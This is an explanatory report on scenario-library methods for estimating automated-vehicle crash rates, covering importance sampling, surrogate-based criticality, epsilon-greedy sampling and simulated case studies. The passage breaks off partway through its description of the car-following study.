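# Testing scenario library generation for automated vehicles: the framework of Shuo Feng, Henry X. Liu and colleagues

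## Why road testing was too slow, and what was tried before 2019

Testing scenario library generation is a method for estimating how safe an automated vehicle is without driving it for hundreds of millions of miles. A tester collects traffic situations that are plausible and difficult, runs the vehicle mostly through those, and then corrects the results statistically to find the crash rate the vehicle would have in ordinary traffic. Shuo Feng, Henry X. Liu and colleagues set out the method in two papers, posted as preprints in May 2019. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* gave the framework and its proofs, and *Part II* applied it to three driving tasks (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019). IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems published Part I online in February 2020 and in print in March 2021. Liu was a professor of civil and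 environmental engineering at the University of Michigan, where he directed the US Department of Transportation's regional Center for Connected and Automated Transportation. Feng was completing a doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing and visiting Liu's department.

The problem is fairly new because cars used to rely on human drivers. US federal safety standards cover a vehicle's components and design features, while licence examiners assess driving skill. An automated vehicle also needs something like the licence test, and it was unclear what that test should contain or how long it should last.

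### A car cuts in

Suppose a car from the next lane moves in front of the vehicle under test (the "test vehicle" from here on) on a highway. This cut-in is an example of a scenario, a short traffic situation that a tester can describe with a list of numbers, which Feng and colleagues write as x. Two numbers describe most of a cut-in: the gap between the other car's rear bumper and the test vehicle's front bumper as the other car crosses the lane marking, and the difference in speed between the two cars. If the gap is 20 metres and closing at 5 metres per second, the cars will collide in four seconds unless one of them reacts.

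The car that cuts in is a background vehicle, meaning a vehicle whose behaviour the tester sets. Everything else, such as the type of road, the number of lanes and the weather, belongs to the operational design domain, the conditions in which the driving system is supposed to work. The domain also limits x, for instance by capping speeds. In the simplest version of the cut-in, the background vehicle holds a constant speed after changing lanes, so x has only two entries.

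A tester also needs to know how often each kind of cut-in happens. This is what naturalistic driving data are for: recordings of ordinary people driving as they normally do, in cars fitted with instruments. Feng and colleagues used the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a programme in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that logged 34.9 million miles from 2,842 vehicles. Only 98 of those cars carried the equipment that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and the position of the lane markings, but that was enough to yield 414,770 cut-ins. Sort these by gap and speed difference, divide each count by the total, and the result is the exposure frequency P(x), the probability that a cut-in on the road takes the form x. (Strictly, on the roads around Ann Arbor.)

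### Counting crashes

The obvious way to estimate a crash rate is to drive the vehicle and count its crashes. If the test vehicle meets n cut-ins and crashes in m of them, the estimate is m/n. Statisticians call this crude Monte Carlo estimation. It works equally well on a road or in a simulator, provided the cut-ins occur as often as they do in real traffic.

How large must n be? Let p be the true crash rate. The standard deviation of m/n is √(p(1−p)/n). Multiply it by z, a constant that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), and the product is half the width of the confidence interval. Dividing by p gives the relative half-width, which measures the error as a share of the thing being estimated. To keep this below some chosen β, the tester needs

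n ≥ z²(1−p) / (β²p)

If a vehicle crashes in 0.11% of cut-ins (p = 0.0011), estimating that rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes roughly n = 87,200 cut-ins, the product of z²/β² (about 96) and (1−p)/p (about 908). Only about 96 of those cut-ins would end in a crash. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used this formula to explain that plain sampling is slow because n goes to infinity as p approaches zero. Simulation makes each test cheaper but does not reduce n.

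For deaths the arithmetic is much worse. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked it out for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, with the record of American drivers in 2013 as the benchmark. These are the miles a fleet would need:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
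| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles come from the same calculation as before. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. It would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles, 400 years for the 8.8 billion and about 500 for the 11 billion. If the automated cars were only 5% better than human drivers, the 11 billion miles would rise to 215 billion. At the time of the report, Google's fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven some 1.3 million autonomous miles.

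The imaginary fleet would need a little over two years to drive the 51 million miles in the crash column. That seems more manageable, but developers keep changing their software. Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues pointed out in *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles* that a functional change would mean repeating the whole test.

One reasonable objection to the RAND calculation is that it assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, argued that developers take many precautions when building such a vehicle, so it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence they already have. Crashes are still just as rare, though, and Kalra and Paddock themselves concluded that developers needed other methods, including accelerated testing and simulation.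 They also warned that even these might leave the cars' safety uncertain when they went on sale.

### Importance sampling

The way out that matters most for what follows is an old statistical technique for rare events, which engineers and financial analysts had used long before anyone applied it to cars. Instead of waiting for dangerous cut-ins, the tester stages them more often than they occur and then discounts the results. Write A for a crash of the test vehicle and q(x) for the distribution from which the tester draws scenarios, the importance function. Then

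P(A) = Σ P(A|x) P(x)

= Σ [P(A|x) P(x)/q(x)] q(x)

≈ (1/n) Σ P(A|xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

The first line sums the crash probability over all scenarios, weighting each by how often it occurs. The next line multiplies and divides by q(x), which leaves the sum unchanged. The last line replaces the sum with an average over the n scenarios the tester has drawn.

The weight P(x)/q(x) removes the bias. Suppose a certain tight cut-in makes up one in 1,000 cut-ins on the road, and the tester makes it one in ten. It now appears 100 times too often, so each crash in it counts as a hundredth of a crash. A scenario that the tester stages less often than it occurs on the road gets a weight above one. On average, the weighting exactly cancels the change in frequency, provided q is above zero for every scenario that happens on the road and can end in a crash, since weighting can't make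 up for a scenario that is never drawn.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing q well. Any q that meets that condition gives an unbiased answer, but a poor choice can make the answer very noisy, because a few crashes with enormous weights may dominate the average.

### Earlier approaches

The industry's standard method was the test matrix, a fixed list of manoeuvres that experts drew up from crash records. Euro NCAP's trials of automatic emergency braking are an example. These tests are quick and repeatable, but the list is public and never changes, so a manufacturer can tune a car to pass them. A good score is then little evidence of how the car will handle other situations. Feng and colleagues made this objection, as Zhao and colleagues had before them. Crash records are also a doubtful guide because they describe human drivers' mistakes, and automated vehicles may fail in different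 ways.

In worst-case evaluation, the engineer writes equations for the vehicle and uses an optimiser to find the input that does the most damage, rather than working from a fixed list. *Worst-case Vehicle Evaluation Methodology*, by Ma and Peng, applied this to the rollover and jackknifing of an articulated truck. *Worst Case Scenarios Generation and Its Application on Driving*, by Jung, Jung and colleagues (2007), searched for the steering pattern that would make a vehicle roll furthest, and found patterns more severe than those of the US road safety agency. The method is good for finding weaknesses, but Feng and colleagues criticised it as a measure of safety because it requires exact knowledge of the vehicle's dynamics and driving behaviour, and ignores how likely the worst case is. Their extreme example was a meteor striking the car, which is dangerous but too unlikely to be useful in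 testing.

PEGASUS, a German project sponsored by the economics ministry, ran from January 2016 to June 2019 and aimed to develop a common approval procedure for the whole industry. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which coordinated the work, lists 17 partners on its *PEGASUS* page, including Audi, BMW, Bosch and Volkswagen. The project collected recordings from field trials, everyday traffic and accident files in a database, sorted them into scenario types, and built distributions of each type's parameters. When the engineers picked tests from the database, they added ratings for exposure, severity and controllability, the three components of risk in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

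Feng and colleagues objected that scenarios chosen for their risk may not reflect real driving conditions, and that PEGASUS searched every possible combination of parameters, which is impractical once a scenario has more than a few. The first objection seems a little harsh, since PEGASUS recorded exposure and drew on real traffic. The two approaches differ more sharply in the results they produce. Hungar, Köster and Mazzega (2017), in *Test Specifications for Highly Automated Driving Functions*, proposed giving each scenario a level of criticality that the automated system must not exceed, so a vehicle would pass or fail each test but would not receive a crash rate.

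Feng and colleagues also considered black-box search, citing 2018 work by G. E. Mullins and colleagues. This method requires no equations from the tester. A program runs the vehicle through a scenario and uses the outcome to choose the next one, gradually finding the difficult scenarios. But these scenarios are specific to that vehicle, so the search has to start again for each new vehicle.

### Zhao and colleagues' accelerated evaluation

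Ding Zhao, Henry Lam, Huei Peng and others, also at Michigan, applied importance sampling to the problem. Peng had co-written both of the worst-case papers above, but the group criticized the worst-case approach for ignoring probability. Their lane-change paper appeared in IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems in 2017, and their car-following paper appeared there in 2018.

The lane-change study started from 403,581 lane changes in the same Ann Arbor recordings. Zhao and colleagues kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing, fitted probability distributions to the gap and the time to collision, and then skewed those distributions towards more dangerous values. They chose how far to skew them using the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulated lane changes, shifts the distribution towards those that end in the event of interest, and repeats. The target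 is a distribution that contains only crashes, each in proportion to how often it would occur. A single test drawn from that distribution would give the exact crash rate, but constructing it requires already knowing the crash rate.

Their test vehicle was a simulation, with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking loosely modelled on a 2011 Volvo. For conflicts, in which the vehicle comes too close to the other car without necessarily hitting it, crude Monte Carlo took 5,900 simulated lane changes to converge and the accelerated method took 364, with estimates that agreed. The saving looks far larger in miles, 45,300 against 16.4, because a road test also includes the average of 7.64 miles between such lane changes. Importance sampling accounts for a factor of about 16, and skipping the miles between lane changes accounts for a further factor of about 170. For crashes, crude Monte Carlo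 took 47.1 million miles and the accelerated method took 4,020.

Car-following is harder than a lane change, which needs only a few random numbers drawn once, because the car in front speeds up and slows down all the time. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) had to draw its acceleration afresh at each of up to 119 time steps. They showed that q must be chosen carefully, because when they drew the accelerations from a uniform distribution, a million simulations gave them almost no information about the crash rate. So they computed the most probable sequence of accelerations leading to a crash at each possible moment, and shifted the lead car's behaviour towards that sequence. The estimate then took 3,840 simulations instead of the 430 million that crude Monte Carlo needed, or about 112,000 times fewer. For conflicts,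 which are much more common than crashes, it took 328 times fewer. (All of these figures are for 20% precision at 80% confidence, a looser standard than the 95% in the example above.) The method also found a pattern missing from the Euro NCAP protocol of the day, in which the lead car pulls away, the test vehicle speeds up to close the gap, and the lead car then brakes hard.

Feng and colleagues credited this work with introducing importance sampling to the field, and Zhao supplied data for their own cut-in study. They also saw two limits in it, and Zhao's papers confirm both. First, the cross-entropy search tunes q by repeatedly running the vehicle under test. In the conflict study it took about ten rounds of 100 lane changes, none of which count towards the 364. This is manageable with a few variables, but the amount of testing rises steeply as their number grows. Second, the car-following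 method avoids the search by solving an optimisation problem, but its equations include the test vehicle's own mass, drag and controller settings. An outside tester will rarely have these, and a vehicle driven by a neural network has no such simple equations.

This second limit is not absolute, because the weights correct for any admissible q. A wrong model of the test vehicle would slow the evaluation but leave the estimate unbiased. A rough model might therefore work if it resembled the real vehicle closely enough to be useful for finding the right scenarios.

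### Four questions

Part I divides the task into four questions. The first is how to describe a scenario, that is, which numbers go into x and which the operational design domain fixes in advance. The second is what to measure. Most earlier work measured only safety. Feng and colleagues also wanted to score how well a car completes driving tasks, because a car so cautious that it can never change lanes in time for its exit would pass a safety test and still be useless. The third is how to generate the library for a given measure, which in their framework means constructing q(x) without knowing which vehicle will be tested. The fourth is how to evaluate a particular vehicle once the library exists.

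## The 2019–2020 method: scoring, finding and sampling critical scenarios

The ideal importance function gives each scenario a sampling probability proportional to P(A|x)P(x), as Owen (2018) explains in the lectures *Monte Carlo*. Testers cannot construct this function without already knowing the crash rate. Feng and colleagues kept the formula but used a stand-in for the unknown vehicle.

### Criticality

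The stand-in is the surrogate model, a simple driver model that the tester can simulate as often as necessary. Write S for a crash of the surrogate (or a failure, if the test concerns a driving task). The criticality of a scenario is

V(x) = P(S|x) P(x)

P(x) is the exposure frequency from the driving recordings. P(S|x), the maneuver challenge, is the probability, found by simulation, that the surrogate crashes in scenario x. The idea grew out of the ISO 26262 risk ratings. In *Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Testing Scenario Design and Implementation*, a 2023 project report for the US Department of Transportation, Feng, Bao and Liu explained that the choice of event covers severity, P(S|x) covers controllability, and P(x) covers exposure.

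Because criticality is a product, a scenario needs both factors to score well, so the meteor strike scores close to zero. If the surrogate always crashes in two scenarios with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, the more common one scores a thousand times higher, whereas worst-case evaluation would treat them alike.

The method uses a surrogate because an outside tester can't see the vehicle's internal workings, and because one library should serve many vehicles. Feng and colleagues assumed that well-developed automated vehicles share some basic behaviour, such as keeping a safe distance. They would have preferred to fit the surrogate to recordings of automated vehicles, but very little of that data was public, so they used human driving data. They argued that situations that are hard for people are sensible tests for machines, and that many driving systems learn by imitating people. This is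 a reasonable starting point, but it is in tension with the complaint that crash records describe human mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, still multiply exposure by challenge and use a human driver model as the surrogate.

### Finding the critical scenarios

The library, written Φ, contains every scenario whose criticality exceeds a threshold γ. The tester can score every combination of values when there are two variables, but many variables produce too many combinations, so the tester has to search for the critical ones.

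A standard optimiser tries a point, works out which direction improves the score, and moves that way. This doesn't work on criticality, because the surrogate never crashes in most scenarios. V is exactly zero in those scenarios and at all the neighbouring points, so the optimiser has no slope to follow and can only guess at random.

Feng and colleagues therefore had the optimiser minimise a different function, the auxiliary objective. For the cut-in, it adds the surrogate's closest approach to a collision, measured in time, to the scenario's distance from the region that contains most recorded cut-ins. Even a harmless cut-in has a closest approach, so the function nearly always has a slope for the optimiser to follow. The function can be fairly crude because it only guides the search, and V still determines which scenarios enter the library.

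The optimiser starts from many scattered points because a single start would lead only to the nearest dip. Each run that ends at a scenario with V above γ supplies a seed. The program checks the scenarios neighbouring each seed, keeps those with V above γ, checks their neighbours, and continues until it reaches the edge of the critical region. With this technique, called seed-fill and also used by the paint-bucket tool in drawing software, the program avoids scoring the empty space between regions.

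Feng and colleagues demonstrated the search on two bumpy mathematical functions used to test optimisers, with 50 starting points for one and 100 for the other. The search recovered the high regions of both, using a threshold they set by hand. There is no proof that the search finds every region. If no run ends inside an isolated patch of critical scenarios, seed-fill will not reach that patch either.

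### The sampling rule

A library can also be incomplete because the test vehicle crashes in places where the surrogate does not. For this reason Feng and colleagues did not test only from the library. With probability 1−ε the tester draws a scenario from the library in proportion to its criticality, and with a small probability ε draws one from outside it, all equally likely:

q(x) = (1−ε) V(x)/W, if x is in the library

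q(x) = ε/(N−N_Φ), if it is not

Here W is the total criticality of the library, N is the number of possible scenarios, and N_Φ is the number in the library. This is called ε-greedy sampling, a name from reinforcement learning. Sampling is purely greedy when ε is zero. The estimate P̂(A) is the same weighted average as before, with this q(x) in the weights.

A toy example, invented for this report, shows how the rule works. Suppose there are only four kinds of cut-in, and the surrogate always crashes in the tight and extreme kinds and never in the other two. The library contains only the tight cut-in, and ε is 0.091 (explained below).

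| Cut-in | P(x) | V(x) | q(x) | Weight of a crash, P/q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roomy | 0.90 | 0 | 0.030 | 29.7 |
| Moderate | 0.0989 | 0 | 0.030 | 3.3 |
| Tight | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.909 | 0.0011 |
| Extreme | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.0033 |

The tight cut-in makes up one in 1,000 cut-ins on the road and about nine in ten of the tests.

### What Feng and colleagues proved

The estimate P̂(A) is unbiased under ε-greedy sampling (Part I, Theorem 1). Every scenario has some chance of being selected, so P̂(A) averages out to the true crash rate over many repeated evaluations, however poor the surrogate is. Greedy sampling is unbiased only if the vehicle never crashes in scenarios outside the library.

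The toy example shows why that condition matters. Suppose a vehicle behaves exactly like the surrogate, so its true crash rate is 0.0011. A greedy tester would stage only tight cut-ins. Every test would end in a crash that counts as 0.001, so the estimate would be 0.001 however many tests were run. The results would have no spread, but the estimate would still be 9% too low.

Theorem 2 concerns efficiency. Under greedy sampling, and if the vehicle never crashes outside the library, the variance of a single weighted result is

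σ² = Σ [P(x)²/q(x)] [P(A|x) − (μ/W) P(S|x)]²

where μ is the vehicle's true crash rate and the sum runs over the library. The last bracket compares the vehicle with a rescaled surrogate. If the vehicle's crash probability is the same multiple of the surrogate's in every scenario, each bracket is zero, the variance is zero, and one test gives the exact answer. Feng and colleagues said plainly that no real vehicle will meet these conditions. The theorem is useful because it locates the inefficiency in the mismatch between surrogate and vehicle, which their later adaptive method tries to reduce.

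The proof also assumes that the tester can observe P(A|x) directly, but one run of a scenario shows only whether the vehicle crashed. This makes no difference if x fully determines the outcome, as it may in a simple simulation. A real vehicle, however, may brake slightly later on one run than on the next. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, proved that random outcomes generally leave a minimum variance that no choice of q can remove. For example, if a vehicle has a 1% chance of crashing in each critical scenario and no chance elsewhere, estimating its crash rate to within 20% at 95% confidence would take about 9,500 tests, even with a perfect surrogate.

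Randomness also changes which q is best. For crash-or-no-crash results, the ideal q under Chen and Choe's formula is proportional to P(x) times the square root of P(A|x). A scenario in which the vehicle crashes one time in 100 should then get a tenth as many tests as an equally common scenario in which it always crashes, whereas sampling in proportion to criticality would give it a hundredth as many.

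Two corollaries tell the tester how to set ε and γ. Let μ_S be the surrogate's own crash rate over all scenarios. Corollary 1 recommends

ε = 1 − W/μ_S

W/μ_S is the share of the surrogate's crash probability that falls inside the library, so ε is the share that falls outside. In the toy example, ε is 1 − 0.001/0.0011, or about 0.091. Choosing ε this way means that only scenarios outside the library add variance if the vehicle's crash probabilities are proportional to the surrogate's.

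The rule sets the amount of exploration from the surrogate alone, so the more of the surrogate's crashes the library captures, the less the tester samples outside it. If the library held both the tight and the extreme cut-in, ε would be zero. The tester would then never stage a moderate cut-in, however the vehicle would behave in one, and the guarantee of Theorem 1 would no longer hold. A cautious tester would keep ε above some minimum. The formula also requires μ_S, which is easy to compute when the tester can score every scenario but harder when the tester is using a search to avoid scoring them all.

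Corollary 2 sets the threshold at γ = mμ_S/(N−N_Φ), where m is a constant of at least one, and bounds the variance:

σ² < μ²(m−ε)²/ε

This again assumes proportional crash probabilities. A larger m gives a smaller library and a weaker bound. The formula is circular because N_Φ depends on γ, so in practice Feng and colleagues replace the denominator with N. This changes little when critical scenarios are rare. With m = 1, the toy example has γ ≈ 0.0004. The tight cut-in is above this value and the extreme one is below it, so the library contains only one scenario.

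The bound is a loose one. For a vehicle identical to the surrogate it guarantees 20% precision at 95% confidence within about 870 tests, whereas the true variance requires only 18. It also grows as ε shrinks, which seems backwards, because a small ε means that the library has captured nearly all of the surrogate's crashes. The same assumptions in fact support a simpler bound, σ² < μ²(m−ε), because the crash shares of the scenarios outside the library must add up to ε. That brings the guarantee down to about 87 tests. (The published bound can fail if ε is more than half of m, a condition that Part I does not mention. With m = 1, this would mean a library that misses over half of the surrogate's crashes.)

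### When the vehicle differs from the surrogate

Unbiasedness holds for any vehicle, but the saving in tests does not. Here are three vehicles in the toy world, each tested with the same library and the same ε, to 20% precision at 95% confidence:

| The vehicle crashes in | True crash rate | Tests with the library | Tests with ordinary sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tight and extreme cut-ins, like the surrogate | 0.11% | 18 | 87,200 |
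| Extreme cut-ins only | 0.01% | 3,070 | 960,000 |
| Tight and extreme cut-ins, and 1 in 100 moderate ones | 0.21% | 71,000 | 45,900 |

The vehicle that crashes only in extreme cut-ins still needs far fewer tests than it would with ordinary sampling. But a tester who expected it to resemble the surrogate and stopped after 20 tests would have a 54% chance of seeing no crashes. That result should at least look suspicious, because the tester can't calculate a relative half-width without any crashes.

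The vehicle with the occasional fault in moderate cut-ins is more worrying, because there is a 97% chance that 100 tests will not reveal the fault. In that case, the tester would see a steady run of crashes in tight cut-ins and an estimate of about 0.11% with an error margin of about 8%, and could reasonably stop testing. The true rate is almost twice as high. In the other 3% of evaluations, a single crash in a moderate cut-in would push the estimate to about 3.4%, some 16 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all evaluations equals the true rate, but a regulator normally sees only one evaluation.

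A fault of this kind is plausible. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If so, some of these vehicles' failures may well occur in situations that a human-like surrogate handles easily.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about this underestimation problem in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, a paper for the AISTATS 2021 conference, under the heading "Perils of under-estimation". Their co-authors included Ding Zhao and Henry Lam, whose lane-change study had used one of the methods they criticised. Suppose a bell-curve variable causes a crash if it is very high or very low, but the tester has noticed only the high side and shifts the sampling there. The estimate settles on the probability of the high side alone, which is half the true value if the two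 sides are equally likely. The error that the tester calculates from the sample remains modest because crashes on the low side almost never appear in it.

Arief and colleagues then reproduced the problem in simulation. In a two-dimensional example with two separate crash regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one region. Its estimate was about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. They also tested a car-following system whose lead car made 15 random changes of acceleration in a minute. Two standard methods gave stable estimates that were lower than those of better-equipped methods. The true crash rate was unknown, but Arief and colleagues concluded that both estimates were too low. Their remedy trains a neural network to draw a deliberately generous boundary around the crash region, which gives an upper bound instead of a best guess.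 The guarantee assumes that any scenario more extreme than a crash is also a crash.

ε-greedy sampling is a partial answer to this objection. It reserves some tests for every scenario outside the library, so a missed crash region will appear eventually and the variance stays finite. How soon it appears depends on how many scenarios share those tests. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the paper on the adaptive method, divided the two-variable cut-in into 3,420 scenarios. With a small library and ε = 0.1, any one missed scenario would come up about once in 34,000 tests. A missed region of 100 neighbouring scenarios would come up about once in 340, which is much better, but many more variables would make the odds poor again.

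Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed an older safeguard, the defensive mixture, which caps the weights by taking some draws from the natural distribution, here P(x). If the toy tester drew its exploratory tests, 9.1% of the total, this way, no crash could have a weight above 11, whereas under ε-greedy sampling a crash in a roomy cut-in has a weight of nearly 30. But the extreme cut-in would come up once in 110,000 tests instead of once in 33. Feng and colleagues defended uniform draws on the ground that no search does better than random sampling when there is no clue to where the missed scenarios are. That seems fair for rare dangers, but a mixture of both kinds of exploration would probably be safer for faults in everyday driving.

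### Unbiased relative to the recorded traffic

A second limitation is that the weights contain P(x), which the tester can only estimate from recorded traffic. Under Theorem 1, the crash-rate estimate is therefore unbiased only for traffic that matches the recordings. If cut-ins elsewhere are tighter than in Ann Arbor, the crash-rate estimate will be wrong there however many tests the tester runs.

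Even for Ann Arbor, the frequencies of the rare cut-ins that matter most are uncertain. Among the 414,770 recorded cut-ins, a kind with a true probability of 0.0001 would appear about 41 times, so its frequency is known only to within about 30%. The error margin from the tests leaves out this uncertainty. When *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019) included it in a lane-change study, the upper confidence limit for the crash rate became roughly 1.5 times as high. Unless the tester smooths the counts, a kind of cut-in that never appears in the recordings has an estimated P(x) of zero. Its weight is then also zero, so the vehicle could crash in every such test without changing the estimate.

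## The three case studies of 2020

In Part II, published in the same journal in 2020, Feng and colleagues tried the method on three simulated driving tasks: handling a cut-in, leaving a highway at an exit, and following another car. The vehicles under test were driving models from earlier papers, and the "on-road" baseline was also a simulation, which drew scenarios as often as they occur in recorded traffic. In their project report, Feng and colleagues described the simulated vehicle as a proof of concept and said that field use would require a real one. Comparing the method with the slower baseline is a good check on the statistics, because both estimate the same number, but it can't show how close that number would be to the crash rate of a real car on a real road.

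### Cut-in

For the two-variable cut-in, Feng and colleagues divided the gap (up to 90 metres) into steps of 2 metres. They divided the speed difference, which ranged from closing at 20 metres per second to separating at 10, into steps of 0.4 metres per second. That makes 45 × 76 = 3,420 scenarios. (The preprint has 47 × 76, which would be 3,572.) They counted an accident whenever the gap fell below one metre.

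The exposure frequencies came from the 414,770 cut-ins in the Safety Pilot recordings. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research centre, describes the Safety Pilot as a one-year trial of crash-avoidance systems for connected vehicles that began in August 2012 and cost over $50 million. Most of the cut-ins were gentle. All those with a frequency above one in 1,000 had a gap of 6 to 88 metres and a closing speed of no more than 2.4 metres per second.

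The surrogate was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead. With the settings used here, it is

acceleration = 2 × [1 − (v/18)⁴ − (s/(R − 4))²]

where v is the driver's speed, R is the gap, and s is the gap the driver would like, which grows with speed and with how fast the cars are closing. On an empty road the driver settles at 18 metres per second, or about 40 miles per hour. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows and the driver brakes. A driver who could brake as hard as this formula demands would rarely hit anything, so Feng and colleagues capped braking at 4 m/s² to make the model capable of crashing.

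This surrogate reacts the same way every time, so it either always crashes in a scenario or never does. The crashes fill one corner of the grid, where the gap is short for the closing speed. In that corner the maneuver challenge is 1, so criticality equals the exposure frequency. The most heavily sampled scenarios have gaps of 30 to 70 metres and closing speeds of 10 to 20 metres per second, so in a typical test a much slower car moves into the lane some distance ahead rather than directly in front of the automated vehicle.

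To find these scenarios, the optimiser minimised the auxiliary objective from 50 starting points. The objective's time-to-collision term includes the cars' current accelerations as well as their speeds. A computer could easily have scored all 3,420 scenarios, so the search served as a demonstration for larger problems.

The library contained 184 scenarios, or 5.4% of the total. Part II gives the threshold as 1/3,420, or 0.00029, and omits the surrogate's crash rate μ_S, which was in the formula in Part I. Taken literally, each of the 184 scenarios would add at least 0.00029 to the surrogate's crash rate, so the surrogate would crash in more than 5% of all cut-ins. Feng and colleagues presumably divided the criticality scores by μ_S first, so that the scores added up to one.

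The test vehicle was the simulated car from the lane-change study by Zhao and colleagues. Using the library, with ε = 0.05, Feng and colleagues estimated its accident rate to within 30% after 51 tests. The baseline took 96,300 tests, about 1,888 times as many, and converged to the same rate. (Part II sets "α = 0.95", which in its own notation would mean 5% confidence. It must mean 95%.)

At ε = 0.05, only two or three of the 51 tests would normally come from outside the library, and there is a 7% chance that none would. The tests therefore explore very few of the other 3,236 scenarios. The estimate is credible because it agrees with the baseline, but a tester with a real vehicle would not have that baseline.

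### Highway exit

The next study measured functionality, meaning whether the vehicle completes its task. The test vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, 200 metres from an exit, and has less than seven seconds to move into the right-hand lane before reaching it.

Two background vehicles occupy the right-hand lane. The four variables are their starting positions, from 100 metres behind the test vehicle to 200 metres ahead, and their speeds, from 20 to 40 metres per second. Both hold their speed unless they come within 2 metres of each other; then the one behind matches the speed of the one in front. With 61 positions and 21 speeds for each car, there are 61² × 21², or about 1.64 million, scenarios. Feng and colleagues acknowledged in the project report that this is a simplified exit, which they used to demonstrate the method.

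Feng and colleagues measured the difficulty of an exit by how much choice the vehicle has about when and where to change lanes. Time to collision is little use for this, since a vehicle can miss its exit without coming close to anything. They considered every point in time and space at which the vehicle might change lanes, then excluded those it could not reach within its limits on speed and acceleration, those beyond the exit, and those that would leave too little time between it and a background vehicle. The smaller the remaining feasible area, the more difficult the exit. In one example, two background vehicles start 25 and 100 metres behind the test vehicle, and both are faster than it. Their paths divide the feasible area into three pieces, one for each gap the test vehicle could use.

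This measure treats every feasible lane change as equally easy, even if one requires full acceleration and another almost none. But as in the cut-in study, it only guides the search.

The traffic data came from the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) project, in which 108 volunteers took turns driving 16 Honda Accords for 40 days each. Feng and colleagues kept only the data from daytime highway driving on dry roads, at 20 metres per second or more and without cruise control. This gave them about 50,000 car-following events, from which they took the speeds and spacing of the two background vehicles. They assumed the leading vehicle was equally likely to start anywhere in its range.

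In the IVBSS trial, the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute studied how a crash-warning system affected people's driving. According to *ITS Research Success Stories*, the system was off for each driver's first 12 days and on for the other 28. The selection criteria in Part II do not separate these periods. If the warnings led people to keep more distance from other vehicles, the exposure frequencies reflect somewhat more careful traffic than usual.

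The surrogate was MOBIL, a model of human lane changing. It scores a lane change by adding the driver's gain in acceleration to the gains or losses of the cars behind, which are multiplied by a politeness factor. Feng and colleagues set this factor to 0.1, so the modeled driver gave little weight to the cars behind, and added a planner that positions the car before the lane change. The test vehicle used a different model, by J. Nilsson and colleagues, which compares lanes by travel time and available gaps.

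The search began from 100 points and produced a library of 1,895 scenarios, or 0.12% of the total. With ε = 0.10, the tester needed about 2,600 tests to estimate the failure rate to within 20%, whereas the baseline needed 660,000, about 255 times as many. This ratio was much higher in the cut-in study.

### Car-following

In the car-following study, the test vehicle follows a background vehicle for 30 seconds, and the background vehicle can change its acceleration every second. A scenario consists of the background vehicle's initial speed, the initial gap and speed difference, and 30 accelerations, which makes 33 variables. With 45,885 possible combinations of initial values and 31 possible accelerations at each second, there are 45,885 × 31³⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁴⁹, scenarios. A computer that scored a billion scenarios per second would need about 10³³ years to score them all.

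Feng and colleagues avoided the list by treating the drive as a Markov decision process, a sequence of states and actions in which the next step depends only on the present state. Here the state s is the lead car's speed, the gap and the speed difference, and the action u is the lead car's acceleration. The surrogate, which is again the Intelligent Driver Model, determines how the following car responds. Many different drives pass through the same state, and what can happen next is the same for all of them. The program therefore needs to work out the danger of each state only once. With 45,885 states and 31 actions, the table has about 1.4 million entries. (The preprint says 140,000.)

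Each entry is a miniature version of criticality:

Q(s,u) = P(S|u,s) P(u|s)

P(u|s) is how often drivers in that state choose that acceleration, and P(S|u,s) is the probability that the surrogate eventually crashes if they do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the lead driver brakes at 3.4 m/s² with a probability of 0.002 and the surrogate then crashes half the time. Q is 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. If braking at 4 m/s² always leads to a crash but has a probability of 0.0005, its Q is 0.0005.

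The tester builds a scenario one second at a time. After drawing a dangerous starting state, the tester picks each acceleration with probability

P(u|s,S) = Q(s,u) / Σ Q(s,u′)

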